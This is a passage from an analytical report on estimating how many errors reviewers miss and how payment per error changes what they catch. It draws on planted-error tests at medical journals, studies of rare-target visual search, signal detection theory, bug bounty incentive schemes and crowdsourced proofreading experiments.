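The reasoning is similar to that for seeding. The second reader found 6 of the 12 errors that the first reader found, so her catch rate is about 50%. The 10 errors she found are then about half of the total, which makes the total about 20. Together, the readers found 16 different errors, so about four remain. *Context Engineering* (2026) calls this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator and credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections. It is one of the capture-recapture methods, named after the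 wildlife surveys that also inspired seeding. The tester has to record who found each error, because a merged list of 16 errors doesn't show how many both readers found.

Pólya's formula assumes that the readers work independently and that the errors one reader finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest. The second assumption often fails because some errors are obvious. Suppose a text has 10 obvious errors that each reader has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 subtle ones that each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reader finds 11 errors, and the two have 8.3 in common. The formula gives 11 × 11/8.3, or about 15, when the true number is 30. The estimate is too low because both readers find mostly the obvious errors. It can also be too high if the readers divide up the work or have different specialties, since their lists then overlap less.

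Planted errors let a tester check the formula, because she knows what total it should give. Song's experiment, with 150 planted errors, allows a rough check. Two separate reviews by the same model together matched 42.7% of the errors, or about 64. Song also reports that 52.2% of the errors in either of two reviews by the same model appear in both. If that figure applies to the same pairs of reviews, each review found about 49 errors, and 33 were common to both. Pólya's formula then gives a total of about 73, less than half the true number. Song had no raw outputs for these reviews, so the figures are only suggestive, but they fit the expectation that two runs of one model do not work well as independent reviewers.

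Software inspection researchers have developed estimators with weaker assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether they allow bugs to differ in difficulty, reviewers to differ in skill, both, or neither. It cites a systematic review that found three estimators to be the most studied and most effective in software engineering. Two of the three allow bugs to differ in difficulty, which is evidence against relying on the simple formula. These estimators need more reviewers, because the tester has to distinguish errors that nearly everyone finds from those that only one person finds. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors.

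### Sampling error

Even with perfect scoring, a small number of planted errors gives an imprecise catch rate. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 has an observed rate of 60%, but she might have done better or worse on another 20. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. It contains every true catch rate *p* that satisfies

|0.6 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/20)

and runs from about 39% to 78%. A critic who caught 15 of the same 20 errors might be no better than the first. To narrow the interval to about ten percentage points on either side, the tester would need more than 90 errors. The uncertainty also carries over to seeding. With nine native errors found, catch rates of 78% and 39% imply totals of about 12 and 23, and this range ignores the luck involved in finding those nine.

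The Wilson interval assumes that each error is an independent trial. But errors in the same paper share a subject and a style, so a critic may catch many or miss most of them depending on whether they understand the paper. To allow for this, Nguyen and colleagues draw a new set of papers at random from the ones they scored, with some papers appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the catch rate. They repeat this 5,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

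Repeated runs can create the same false precision. Kwon tested review systems on eight pieces of code, three times each, which gave 24 results per system. One system found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. A standard test that assumes independent runs gave a p-value of 0.017, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. But a system's three runs on the same piece of code usually agreed. In 21 of 32 combinations of system and code, the system found the defect every time or never. When Kwon compared the two systems by piece of code instead, the better one won on five and tied on three. If the two systems were equally good, one or the other would win all five untied comparisons with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, so the difference was no longer significant. Kwon estimated that a clear answer would take 12 to 25 pieces of code, and that more runs on the same eight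 would not provide it.

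## What people catch without payment per error

Medical journals have tested hundreds of their reviewers with planted errors, without offering any reward for finding them. On average, the reviewers reported at most about a third of the serious errors. A bonus has to improve on results like these, but there is no single unpaid catch rate to compare it with, because the rate depends on what reviewers know, what they are told to look for and how often errors occur.

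### Journal reviewers

The largest of these tests took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of randomized trials, removed the authors' names and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. The trials concerned medical records and communication, so reviewers from any specialty could follow them. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. They received the papers several months apart, with the journal's standard guidance and a three-week deadline. They were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study.

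Two researchers then counted the major errors that each review mentioned, without knowing who had written it. Their counts agreed closely with each other, much more than two editors' ratings of the reviews' overall quality did. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They found an even smaller share of the minor errors, between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five, according to Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*.

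The small rise from the first paper to the third may be due entirely to weaker reviewers dropping out, rather than to practice. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

Two earlier tests gave similar results. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Baxt et al. (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, sent the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented paper about a migraine drug. It contained ten major errors, and about two-thirds of the reviewers did not notice that its results failed to support its conclusions.

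| Test | Reviews | Serious errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ*, 1998 | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 1998 | 203 | 10 | About 3.4 (34%) |
| *BMJ* training trial, 2004 | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 per paper | 2.6 to 3.0 (29% to 33%) |

The two *BMJ* tests counted the planted errors that reviewers found but not the false complaints they made, so the tests don't measure precision.

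### Inability or early stopping

Reviewers advise an editor whether to publish a paper, and one fatal flaw can settle that. A reviewer who has found two or three has little reason to list the rest. Schroter and colleagues suggested that some of their reviewers had stopped for this reason.

In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer in a *BMJ* test recalled receiving a paper with eight planted errors and not knowing that it was an experiment. The reviewer listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments.

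But early stopping can't explain all the misses. In the 2008 analysis, reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. The most commonly reported error was biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected each paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of the others. Baxt and colleagues found the same pattern. Reviewers who recommended rejecting the invented paper found 39% of its major errors, while the few who recommended accepting it found only 17%. Reviewers who recommended publication can't have stopped looking because they had already decided to reject the paper, so they either could not recognize the errors they missed or didn't read carefully enough to notice them.

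Reviewers also differed from one another by more than chance would explain. If every reviewer of the first *BMJ* training paper had the same 29% chance of catching each of the nine errors, the number caught would have a standard deviation of

√(9 × 0.29 × 0.71) ≈ 1.4

Houghton gives the actual figure as 1.9. If some errors were harder to find than others, the predicted spread would be lower, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. Some reviewers must have been more skilled or worked harder than others, but the spread alone doesn't show which.

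Another experiment shows more directly that reviewers miss errors they could find. Emerson and colleagues had 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assess one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions were identical except that one described a positive finding and the other described no difference between the treatments. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reports that reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version and gave the identical methods higher marks in the positive version. Because the experiment was randomized, the two groups should have been about equally able, so the reviewers of the positive version overlooked errors that similar reviewers found when the result was less satisfying.

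The experiment changed how critically people read without changing what they knew. This suggests that unpaid reviewers could find more faults than they do, and that a bonus might lead them to. The experiment doesn't show how many more they could find, or whether money would have the same effect as an unwelcome result.

### Training and expertise

Schroter and colleagues ran the *BMJ* trial mainly to test training. After the first paper, they invited one group of reviewers to a full-day workshop, posted a self-taught package to another and gave a third group no training. The groups had found similar numbers of errors in the first paper.

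| Group | Major errors found in second paper | In third paper, about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, training helped people find about one more of the nine major errors. On the third, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for scores on the first paper and for the number of comparisons. Even on its best paper, the best group missed more than five of the nine errors.

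The trained reviewers spent about as long on each paper as the untrained ones, so extra time does not explain why they found more errors. They had probably learned where to look. They also became more willing to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group.

Later reviews of the evidence agree that short training does little. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the randomized trials available by mid-2015 and found that training did not improve the overall quality of reviewers' reports. Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. The two conclusions are compatible, because a reviewer can find one more error without writing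 a noticeably better report.

General experience is a poor guide to who will review well. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) surveyed 306 reviewers at a specialty journal and compared their backgrounds with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. Most characteristics, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict the ratings. An earlier study of *BMJ* reviewers, in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), found that reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote somewhat better reviews, but the number of papers a reviewer refereed per year made no detectable difference. Both studies measured the quality of reviews rather than the share of errors caught.

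Adding a reviewer with the right specialist knowledge seems to help more. Bruce and colleagues combined two trials in which a journal added a statistical reviewer to its usual reviewers. The finished papers improved by 0.58 standard deviations, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.19 to 0.98. One of these trials, *Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles*, also tested the easier step of suggesting a reporting guideline to the reviewers. Adding a statistical reviewer raised the papers' quality score by 5.5 points, while suggesting the guideline raised it by 0.9, which could easily have been chance.

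A statistician may find faults that someone using a checklist misses, because a checklist names a kind of fault but does not teach anyone to recognize it. Similarly, a bonus can get a doctor to read the statistics section twice, but it does not provide the training needed to see what is wrong with it.

None of the trials that Bruce and colleagues collected tested paying reviewers for finding errors. They covered training, statistical reviewers, checklists, hiding authors' names, revealing reviewers' names and ways to make reviewing faster.

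### Time, accountability and knowing about the test

Reviewers who spend more time don't reliably find more errors. All three groups in the *BMJ* training trial spent less time on the third paper than on the first or second, but they did not find fewer errors. This doesn't prove that time is unimportant, because the papers may have differed in difficulty and the weaker reviewers had left by then.

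Unpaid reviewers may also stop reviewing. In Wong and colleagues' study of neurology residents, 64 of the 78 residents reviewed the first altered paper, but only 35 reviewed the third. Most of those who explained a missed review gave their busy schedules as the main reason. Giving residents a mentor did not significantly improve the quality of their reviews. A test that reports only completed reviews leaves out the people who put in the least effort, so its average may overstate how thorough the whole group is.

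Holding reviewers personally responsible had no clear effect on how many faults they found. Godlee et al. asked some reviewers to sign their reports and others to remain anonymous. They also hid the authors' names from some of the reviewers. The groups commented on an average of 1.7 to 2.1 of the eight weaknesses, with no statistically significant differences, and no reviewer found more than five.

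One group of reviewers in this experiment received the paper in the journal's usual way and didn't know it was part of a study. They did no worse than reviewers who knew. This is reassuring for testers who have to obtain consent, but the evidence is weak. By Bruce and colleagues' counts, only 37 of the 221 reports came from the unaware group, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Also, reviewers who know they are in a study don't necessarily know that the paper contains planted errors.

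That more specific knowledge can affect people in opposite ways. Some reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial searched the literature and found that their papers came from published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, some assumed the paper must be good, while others realized somebody had deliberately corrupted it and looked harder.

### Code reviewers

Programmers reviewing code can miss a vulnerability, a fault an attacker could exploit, because they are checking something else, such as whether the code works or is easy to maintain. In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment in which 150 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed a code change containing vulnerabilities. Some received ordinary instructions, and others were explicitly asked to focus on security. The researchers estimated that this request made participants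 eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability.

Most of the benefit came from telling participants what kind of fault to look for. Some also received a security checklist, which brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the vulnerabilities in the change.

A comparison between a paid and an unpaid group could therefore mislead if the payment offer also specifies what to look for. Suppose one group reads "please review this code" and another reads "you will earn $20 for each security hole". The second group has a reward and a more useful instruction. Researchers can isolate the effect of money only if both groups know that the task is to find security holes.

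People miss many faults even when they have clear instructions. Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 freelance developers to examine a small web application for vulnerabilities. None found every confirmed vulnerability. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, just as rank and training mostly failed to predict good reviews at journals.

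Unlike the *BMJ* researchers, Edmundson and colleagues also counted false reports. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities tended to report more false ones too, much like the models in the CriticGPT study. This could be because some developers needed less certainty than others before reporting a vulnerability.

### When errors are rare

Every paper in the journal tests contained serious errors, so the error prevalence (the share of examined items that contain an error) was 100%. Prevalence is far lower in much everyday checking. An airport screener may work for years without seeing a bomb, and radiologists reading screening mammograms (breast X-rays of women without symptoms) find cancer in only a few cases per thousand.

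People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, showed volunteers cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays and asked whether each contained a tool.

| Share of images with a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The volunteers gave up sooner when tools were rare. Someone who has just looked through eighty images without finding a tool learns to say "no" quickly, and so stops searching too early when an image does contain one.

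Rarity also changes how much evidence a sensible person needs. Suppose a faint shadow appears ten times as often on mammograms with cancer as on those without. If half of the women have cancer, a woman with the shadow has a 10/11 chance of having it, or about 91%. If only five in a thousand have cancer, her chance is

(0.005 × 10) / (0.005 × 10 + 0.995) ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. A radiologist who asks for further tests whenever the chance exceeds 10% would act on the shadow in the first group and ignore it in the second, with the same eyesight and the same effort. Some of the extra misses at low prevalence therefore come from a higher reporting threshold.

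Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that volunteers who missed rare objects had sometimes seen them but pressed "no" out of habit and noticed the mistake a moment too late. When volunteers could correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, found that the extra misses persisted with more complicated images, such as those of packed bags. Hasty key presses probably explain part of the effect in simple laboratory tasks, but they cannot fully explain it in harder ones.

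The effect also appears among experts doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's regular screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the later session.

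Prevalence may not account for the whole difference. In the later session, the radiologists were taking part in an experiment rather than treating patients, so they may have read more carefully or asked for further tests more freely. The session, which was full of errors, made them look considerably more thorough than they were in their daily work, and both influences would bias a planted-error test in that direction.

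Airports use planted errors continuously. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener marks anything suspicious, and the software then shows whether the threat was fake and records whether the screener caught it. The planted threat exists only on the screen, which avoids the removal problem in the Linux experiment. Screeners also see threats more often and get regular feedback, so the system trains them as well as testing them. Its scores describe screeners who regularly see fake threats and who might become less watchful if the software stopped adding them.

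Some evidence suggests that this kind of practice helps. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 new screeners on simulated bags. The screeners first completed three blocks without feedback, in which at most 5% of bags contained a threat. In the next block, half of the bags contained a threat and the screeners got feedback on every answer. A final block again had few threats. The screeners caught a larger share of threats when threats were common, and they did better in the final block than in the first three. Part of this improvement came from being more willing to report a threat. Because the final block came soon after the one with feedback, the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

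Most of this evidence comes from people looking at images. Reviewing a manuscript or a program is slower and involves more reasoning, but the same pressures probably apply, because a reviewer who has approved fifty sound programs has less reason to search the next one closely. Planting many errors in one paper can also lower the catch rate, because reviewers may stop early, as seen at the *BMJ*. A tester can reduce that problem by planting one error per document and asking for a full list of faults rather than a verdict.

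Measuring vigilance at a realistic prevalence takes a lot of material. If one document in a hundred contains a planted error, a tester needs 5,000 documents to include 50 errors. That is easy with luggage and possible with mammograms, but hardly any journal could do it with manuscripts. A short test in which most documents contain errors needs far fewer documents, but its catch rate is likely to overestimate what the same people find on an ordinary day.

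## What payment per error should do in theory

A bonus for each accepted report can raise a critic's catch rate by making her search harder, and so more thoroughly. It can also raise the rate without making her more thorough, if she reports suspicions that she would otherwise have kept to herself.

### More searching or a lower threshold

Suppose a tester divides a long manuscript into 100 passages and plants an error in ten of them. A critic paid a flat fee reports four of the errors and wrongly flags two sound passages. An equally able critic paid a bonus per error reports eight of them. She could have read twice as much of the manuscript with the same care, or read no more than the first critic but reported every hunch.

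| Critic | Planted errors reported | False alarms | Precision | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 4 of 10 | 2 | 67% | 1.8 |
| Bonus, reads more | 8 of 10 | 4 | 67% | 2.5 |
| Bonus, reports hunches | 8 of 10 | 16 | 33% | 1.8 |

The catch rate doubles either way, and false alarms at least double. Precision falls only when the critic lowers her reporting threshold.

The last column comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence. In this theory, each passage gives the critic an impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty passages look more suspicious on average, but some sound ones look worse than some faulty ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and the criterion is the critic's reporting threshold on the same scale. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens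 of Signal Detection Theory*, give formulas for both:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*k* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *k* is the criterion, *H* is the share of faulty passages the critic reports, *F* is the share of sound passages she reports, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A critic who starts reporting hunches lowers *k* but doesn't change d′. Reading more raises d′, because she can't tell whether a passage is faulty if she hasn't read it. The tester has to choose the passages before the test, since *F* depends on how many sound ones there are.

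Psychologists who study visual search make a similar distinction. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe a quitting threshold, which is how long someone looks before giving up, and an identification threshold, which is how much evidence they need before calling an item a target. One instruction can affect both thresholds, and a bonus could easily do the same. *Great expectations* predicted that its instructions would change only when people quit. But on hard searches the two groups also differed in how often they clicked on harmless items, so longer searching may not explain the whole effect.

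### One doubtful report

Suppose a critic has noticed something that may be an error. Writing it up takes time worth *c* to her. With probability *q* the adjudicator accepts the report and she earns a bonus *b*. Otherwise she pays a false-claim penalty *f*. Her expected gain is

*qb* − (1 − *q*)*f* − *c*

which is positive when

*q* > (*f* + *c*)/(*b* + *f*)

With a $5 bonus, a writing cost of $0.25 and no penalty, the threshold is 0.25/5, or 5%. She should report a suspicion even if she expects the adjudicator to reject nine out of ten such reports. A $5 penalty raises the threshold to 5.25/10, or 52.5%. The penalty would have to be $14 to make her wait until she is 75% sure of acceptance.

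Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose the same arrangement for testing language models. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses one point, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the threshold rises to 90%. They want the instructions to state this threshold. But a model may not adjust to it, because training with rewards for right answers and penalties for errors usually gives a model one fixed attitude to risk, which it can't adapt to what a particular user wants (*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, 2026). A new penalty could therefore change how readily people report errors without changing how readily a model does.

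The critic's *q* depends partly on how common errors are. Signal detection theory includes this in the criterion that earns her the most. With error prevalence *p*, and an adjudicator who is always right, Locke and Robinson's formula becomes

*k* = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − *p*)/*p* × (*f* + *c*)/(*b* − *c*) ]

The first fraction is the odds that a passage is sound. The second is the ratio of what a false report costs her to what a correct one earns. Suppose a critic with a d′ of 1.5 reads a manuscript in which ten of 100 passages are faulty. Without a penalty, she does best by reporting about nine of the faulty passages and 36 of the sound ones. With a $5 penalty, she does best by reporting about two faulty passages and one sound one. Her catch rate falls from 89% to 22%, although her skill and effort are the same.

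People probably adjust less than the formula prescribes. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which correctly identifying a high tone paid four times as much as identifying a low one. The best criterion was −0.4, but healthy participants averaged −0.13. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) had people judge which of two squares held more dots. Sometimes one answer paid three times as much, and sometimes the screen described it as three times as likely. Both should shift the criterion equally under the formula, but the reward shifted it less. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) also note that people don't easily adapt their criterion to payoffs. Both experiments used quick perceptual judgements, and a reviewer with time to think about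 the penalty may adapt better.

The rule also depends on the chance that the adjudicator accepts the report, which can differ from the chance that the error is real. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), an analysis of 9,942 bug bounty reports, found that nearly identical reports sometimes got different verdicts and that people with better reputations did slightly better. Suppose a newcomer is 60% sure of a fault and expects the adjudicator to accept 80% of the real faults she reports. If the adjudicator rarely accepts false ones, her *q* is at most about 48%, so with a $5 penalty she should not report it.

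Penalties do little to stop nitpicks, because nitpicks are true. If every accepted report earns $5, compare a misplaced comma that the adjudicator will accept with 90% probability and a possible flaw in the main calculation with a *q* of 40%:

| Report | Expected gain, no penalty | Expected gain, $5 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced comma | $4.25 | $3.75 |
| Possible serious flaw | $1.75 | −$1.25 |

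A penalty for false reports discourages people from reporting serious flaws they are unsure about, which are the reports the manuscript's author would most like to see. If a flaw would cost her $1,000 and checking the claim costs $50, she benefits from hearing about any suspected flaw with more than a 5% chance of being real. To discourage nitpicks, the payer has to reject them or pay less for them.

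### How long to search

The decision to stop searching, as *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes it, weighs the time saved against the chance of missing something. A per-error bonus puts a price on the miss. Suppose a program contains *N* bugs and a critic has a chance *r* of finding each one in any given minute. After *t* minutes she should expect about *Nr*e^(−*rt*) new bugs in the next minute. If her time is worth *w* per minute, she should stop when

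*Nr*e^(−*rt*) × (*b* − *c*) = *w*

The invoice program has four bugs. If she has a 5% chance per minute of finding each one, her time is worth $0.50 a minute, and a report still costs $0.25 to write, her best stopping times are as follows.

| Bonus per bug | Stops after | Expected catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 0 minutes | 0% |
| $5 | 13 minutes | 47% |
| $10 | 27 minutes | 74% |
| $20 | 41 minutes | 87% |

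The smallest bonus has no effect, because even the first minute earns only $0.45. With larger bonuses, each doubling has less effect than the one before, so a study may find little difference between two bonuses because both were already large.

The calculation assumes that the bugs are equally hard to find and that the critic knows how many there are. She actually has to guess the number, and her guess matters as much as the price. If she thought the program had only one bug, a $5 payment wouldn't be enough for her to start searching. She also seldom learns what she missed. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) found that how long people took to find targets affected when they gave up on searches where they found nothing. A critic who finds two easy bugs in five minutes and nothing in the next ten may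 reasonably but wrongly conclude that she is done.

Under flat pay, a reviewer gains from searching longer only if it makes the employer more likely to accept the work. If the employer accepts any review with two sensible comments, the reviewer has no reason to continue after the second. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, proofread articles with 20 planted typos. Among workers with no bonus, those guaranteed payment once they found one typo found 1.5 fewer typos on average than those with no guarantee. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers without the guarantee worked harder because they were unsure how many typos they had to find to get paid. Flat pay can therefore contain a hidden incentive, so researchers should report what reviewers believed would happen if they did a poor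 job.

### How critics can exploit each scheme

| Scheme | What it encourages | Likely gaming or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Per-error bonus | Searching until the next find isn't worth the time | Nitpicks, and several reports of one fault |
| Threshold bonus | Searching until the target is safe | Stopping there, or giving up if it looks out of reach |
| First finder only | Speed | Thin reports that nobody has checked |
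| Prizes by rank | Effort among critics close to a prize | Everyone else gives up |
| Severity tiers | Looking for serious faults | Describing mild faults as serious |
| False-claim penalty | Checking before reporting | Withholding doubtful but valuable reports |
| Cap on reports | Sending the best finds | Withholding valid finds, or opening extra accounts |

The simplest way to cheat a per-error bonus is to report one mistake as several. The invoice program's double tax makes the order total, the tax summary and the yearly accounts wrong, so a critic could report three bugs and claim $15 for one mistake. The remedy is to pay once for each underlying mistake. Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019), in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, did this in a contest in which teams wrote programs and then attacked each other's by submitting tests that made them fail. If one fix made several tests pass, the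 organizers treated them as one defect. In the first contest, the programmers resolved 2,252 failing tests with 375 fixes. Some of the repetition came from different teams finding the same bug, but paying per test would still have cost about six times as much as paying per fix.

Once a critic has reached the target for a threshold bonus, she has no reason to split one fault into several, but she also has no reason to keep searching. Ho and colleagues reduced this problem by paying $1 to workers who found 75% of the typos that other workers had found. A worker couldn't know exactly how many typos that was, so she had some reason to keep searching after she thought she had found enough.

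Bug bounties usually pay only the first person to report a bug, as *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) explains. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) argues that the resulting race often produces reports without essential details. Parker and colleagues instead divided the points for a bug equally among the teams that found it. This removes the race, still favours bugs that others will miss, and discourages teams from sharing their finds. However, it would reward a critic for using several accounts. Against one honest rival, a critic would earn half the bounty with one account and three quarters with three.

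Neither rule suits a test of thoroughness. A critic who assumes that others have already reported an obvious bug may leave it out, so her catch rate will understate what she found. Rank prizes also distort the catch rate. If only the top three win, a critic in tenth place gains nothing from one more bug, and a leader with a safe margin may also stop looking. Parker and colleagues published scores during the contest to motivate teams, but teams can also see from a scoreboard when they have no chance of winning.

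Severity tiers discourage nitpicks by paying less for minor errors. In July 2024 Google raised its bug bounties, by up to 200% for the bugs with the greatest impact. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google then received more high-value bugs. But if there is no penalty for overstating severity, a critic should always claim the highest tier she has any chance of getting. The payer can ignore her label and judge the demonstrated effect. In Parker and colleagues' contest, a security bug was worth four times as much as an ordinary one, but the team had to supply a test that proved it.

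Platforms also limit who can report and how often. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, has restricted reporters with a poor record of valid reports and capped how many reports a person can send in a given period. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) also cites platform rules on deposits. Losing a deposit over a rejected report is a false-claim penalty, and so is damage to the reporter's record. Damage to the record hurts newcomers most, because one rejection lowers the share of valid reports from 100% to 50% for someone with one valid report, but only to 95% for someone with 19.

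A planter who knows where the errors are can sell the list to a critic. If the critic earns $5 for each of 20 planted errors, the two have $100 to share. In Parker and colleagues' contest, programmers lost points for every bug that others found in their code, so they had no reason to reveal one. Charging planters for each error found would tempt them to plant errors that no reader could fairly be expected to find. It is safer to pay them a flat sum and not tell them who will review the work. Critics can also sell lists to each other, so the tester can give them different sets of errors.

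### Paying only for planted errors

If the tester pays only for planted errors, the answer key settles every claim, but a critic who reports a native error earns nothing and loses *c*. If the tester also penalizes comments that match nothing in the key, the critic loses *f* + *c*.

She often can't tell which kind of error she has found, so her *q* becomes the probability that the error is on the list. Suppose she is certain that a bug is real but thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody planted it. Without a penalty she should report it, because 30% is above the 5% threshold. With a $5 penalty she should not report it, even though she knows it is real. After several rounds of payment she will also have learned what planted errors look like, so she can search for those and skip the rest, much as CriticGPT did after training on inserted bugs.

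Planted errors can increase the search for native ones if the payer rewards both. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) models a company that invites researchers to look for bugs and gives the prize for each bug to one of its finders at random. In one example, with the amounts scaled up here to dollars, each of two researchers has a private search cost between $0 and $100. The software has a 50% chance of containing a native bug worth $200 to the company, and each researcher who searches has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. The company has $50 for prizes.

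If the company offers the whole $50 for the native bug, a researcher will search only if searching costs her less than about $12, because the prize is too uncertain to justify spending more. The company could instead offer about $34 for the native bug and $16 for a planted one that everyone who searches will find. A researcher will then search if it costs her less than about $22, and the chance that somebody finds an existing native bug rises from about 12% to 21%. The planted bug makes payment for searching more reliable, which is why it helps most when the budget is small.

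This result assumes that a researcher either doesn't search or looks for both bugs. That seldom holds for a long manuscript or program, because a critic can choose which parts to search, and an easy, well-paid planted bug might draw her away from the difficult ones.

Offering different prizes for native and planted bugs also gives the payer a reason to cheat by claiming that a $34 native bug was the $16 planted one. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the company publish a cryptographic commitment to the planted bug before the search and reveal the bug afterwards. The commitment prevents the company from changing which bug it says it planted. Paying the same for both kinds of error avoids this problem and gives critics no reason to guess which errors were planted.

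## Experiments that paid people for errors found

The proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues is the clearest test of whether a bonus raises the share of errors people find, because it combined planted errors with randomly assigned pay. Each article had 500 to 700 words and 20 planted typos, taken from a list of common misspellings. For each typo they found, workers entered the line number, the misspelled word and the correct spelling. The basic fee was $0.50.

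All 1,000 workers accepted the job on the same description and only then learned which of six offers applied to them. Advertising the offers might have attracted different people to each one. One group received no bonus, one received an extra $1 whatever they found, and one received an extra $1 for finding 75% of the typos that other workers found. Half of each group were also guaranteed payment if they found at least one typo. The first typo always came before the third line, so meeting this condition took almost no work.

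| Bonus | Typos found, no guarantee | Typos found, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 1.5 fewer |
| $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | About the same as baseline |
| $1 for finding 75% | 1.3 more | No significant change from the guarantee |

The threshold bonus and the unconditional dollar each raised the catch rate by about 6.5 percentage points. The threshold bonus was cheaper, at an average of $0.97 per worker against $1.50, because only about 47% of workers earned it. Each additional typo found cost about $0.36 with the threshold bonus and $0.77 with the unconditional one.

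The statistical evidence that the threshold bonus helped is moderate. The one-sided p-value was 0.042 after correction for the number of comparisons. In a second experiment with new workers, the same bonus raised the number of typos found by 1.2 (p = 0.049), and the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

### The target and the size of the bonus

In the second experiment, Ho and colleagues varied what workers had to do to earn the dollar.

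| Target | Typos found, compared with no bonus |
|---|---|
| 25% of what others found | 1.1 more (p = 0.082) |
| 75% of what others found | 1.2 more (p = 0.049) |
| 100% of what others found | No significant difference |
| 5 typos | About 0.8 fewer |

Some workers may have given up on the 100% target because they thought it was out of reach. The result for the "5 typos" target, in the last row, is more surprising. With 20 typos in the article, 25% of what others found is at most five, so the two easiest targets were nearly the same. Yet workers with the "5 typos" target found 1.9 fewer typos than workers with the 25% target, a difference far too large to be chance. They apparently also did worse than workers with no bonus, although the researchers did not report a test of that comparison.

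Uncertainty about the 25% target may have led workers to aim higher. But judging by the lines on which they reported typos, the workers with the fixed target did not stop reading earlier in the article, so they must have read less carefully or left out some typos they noticed. If they left some out, their catch rate understates how many they noticed.

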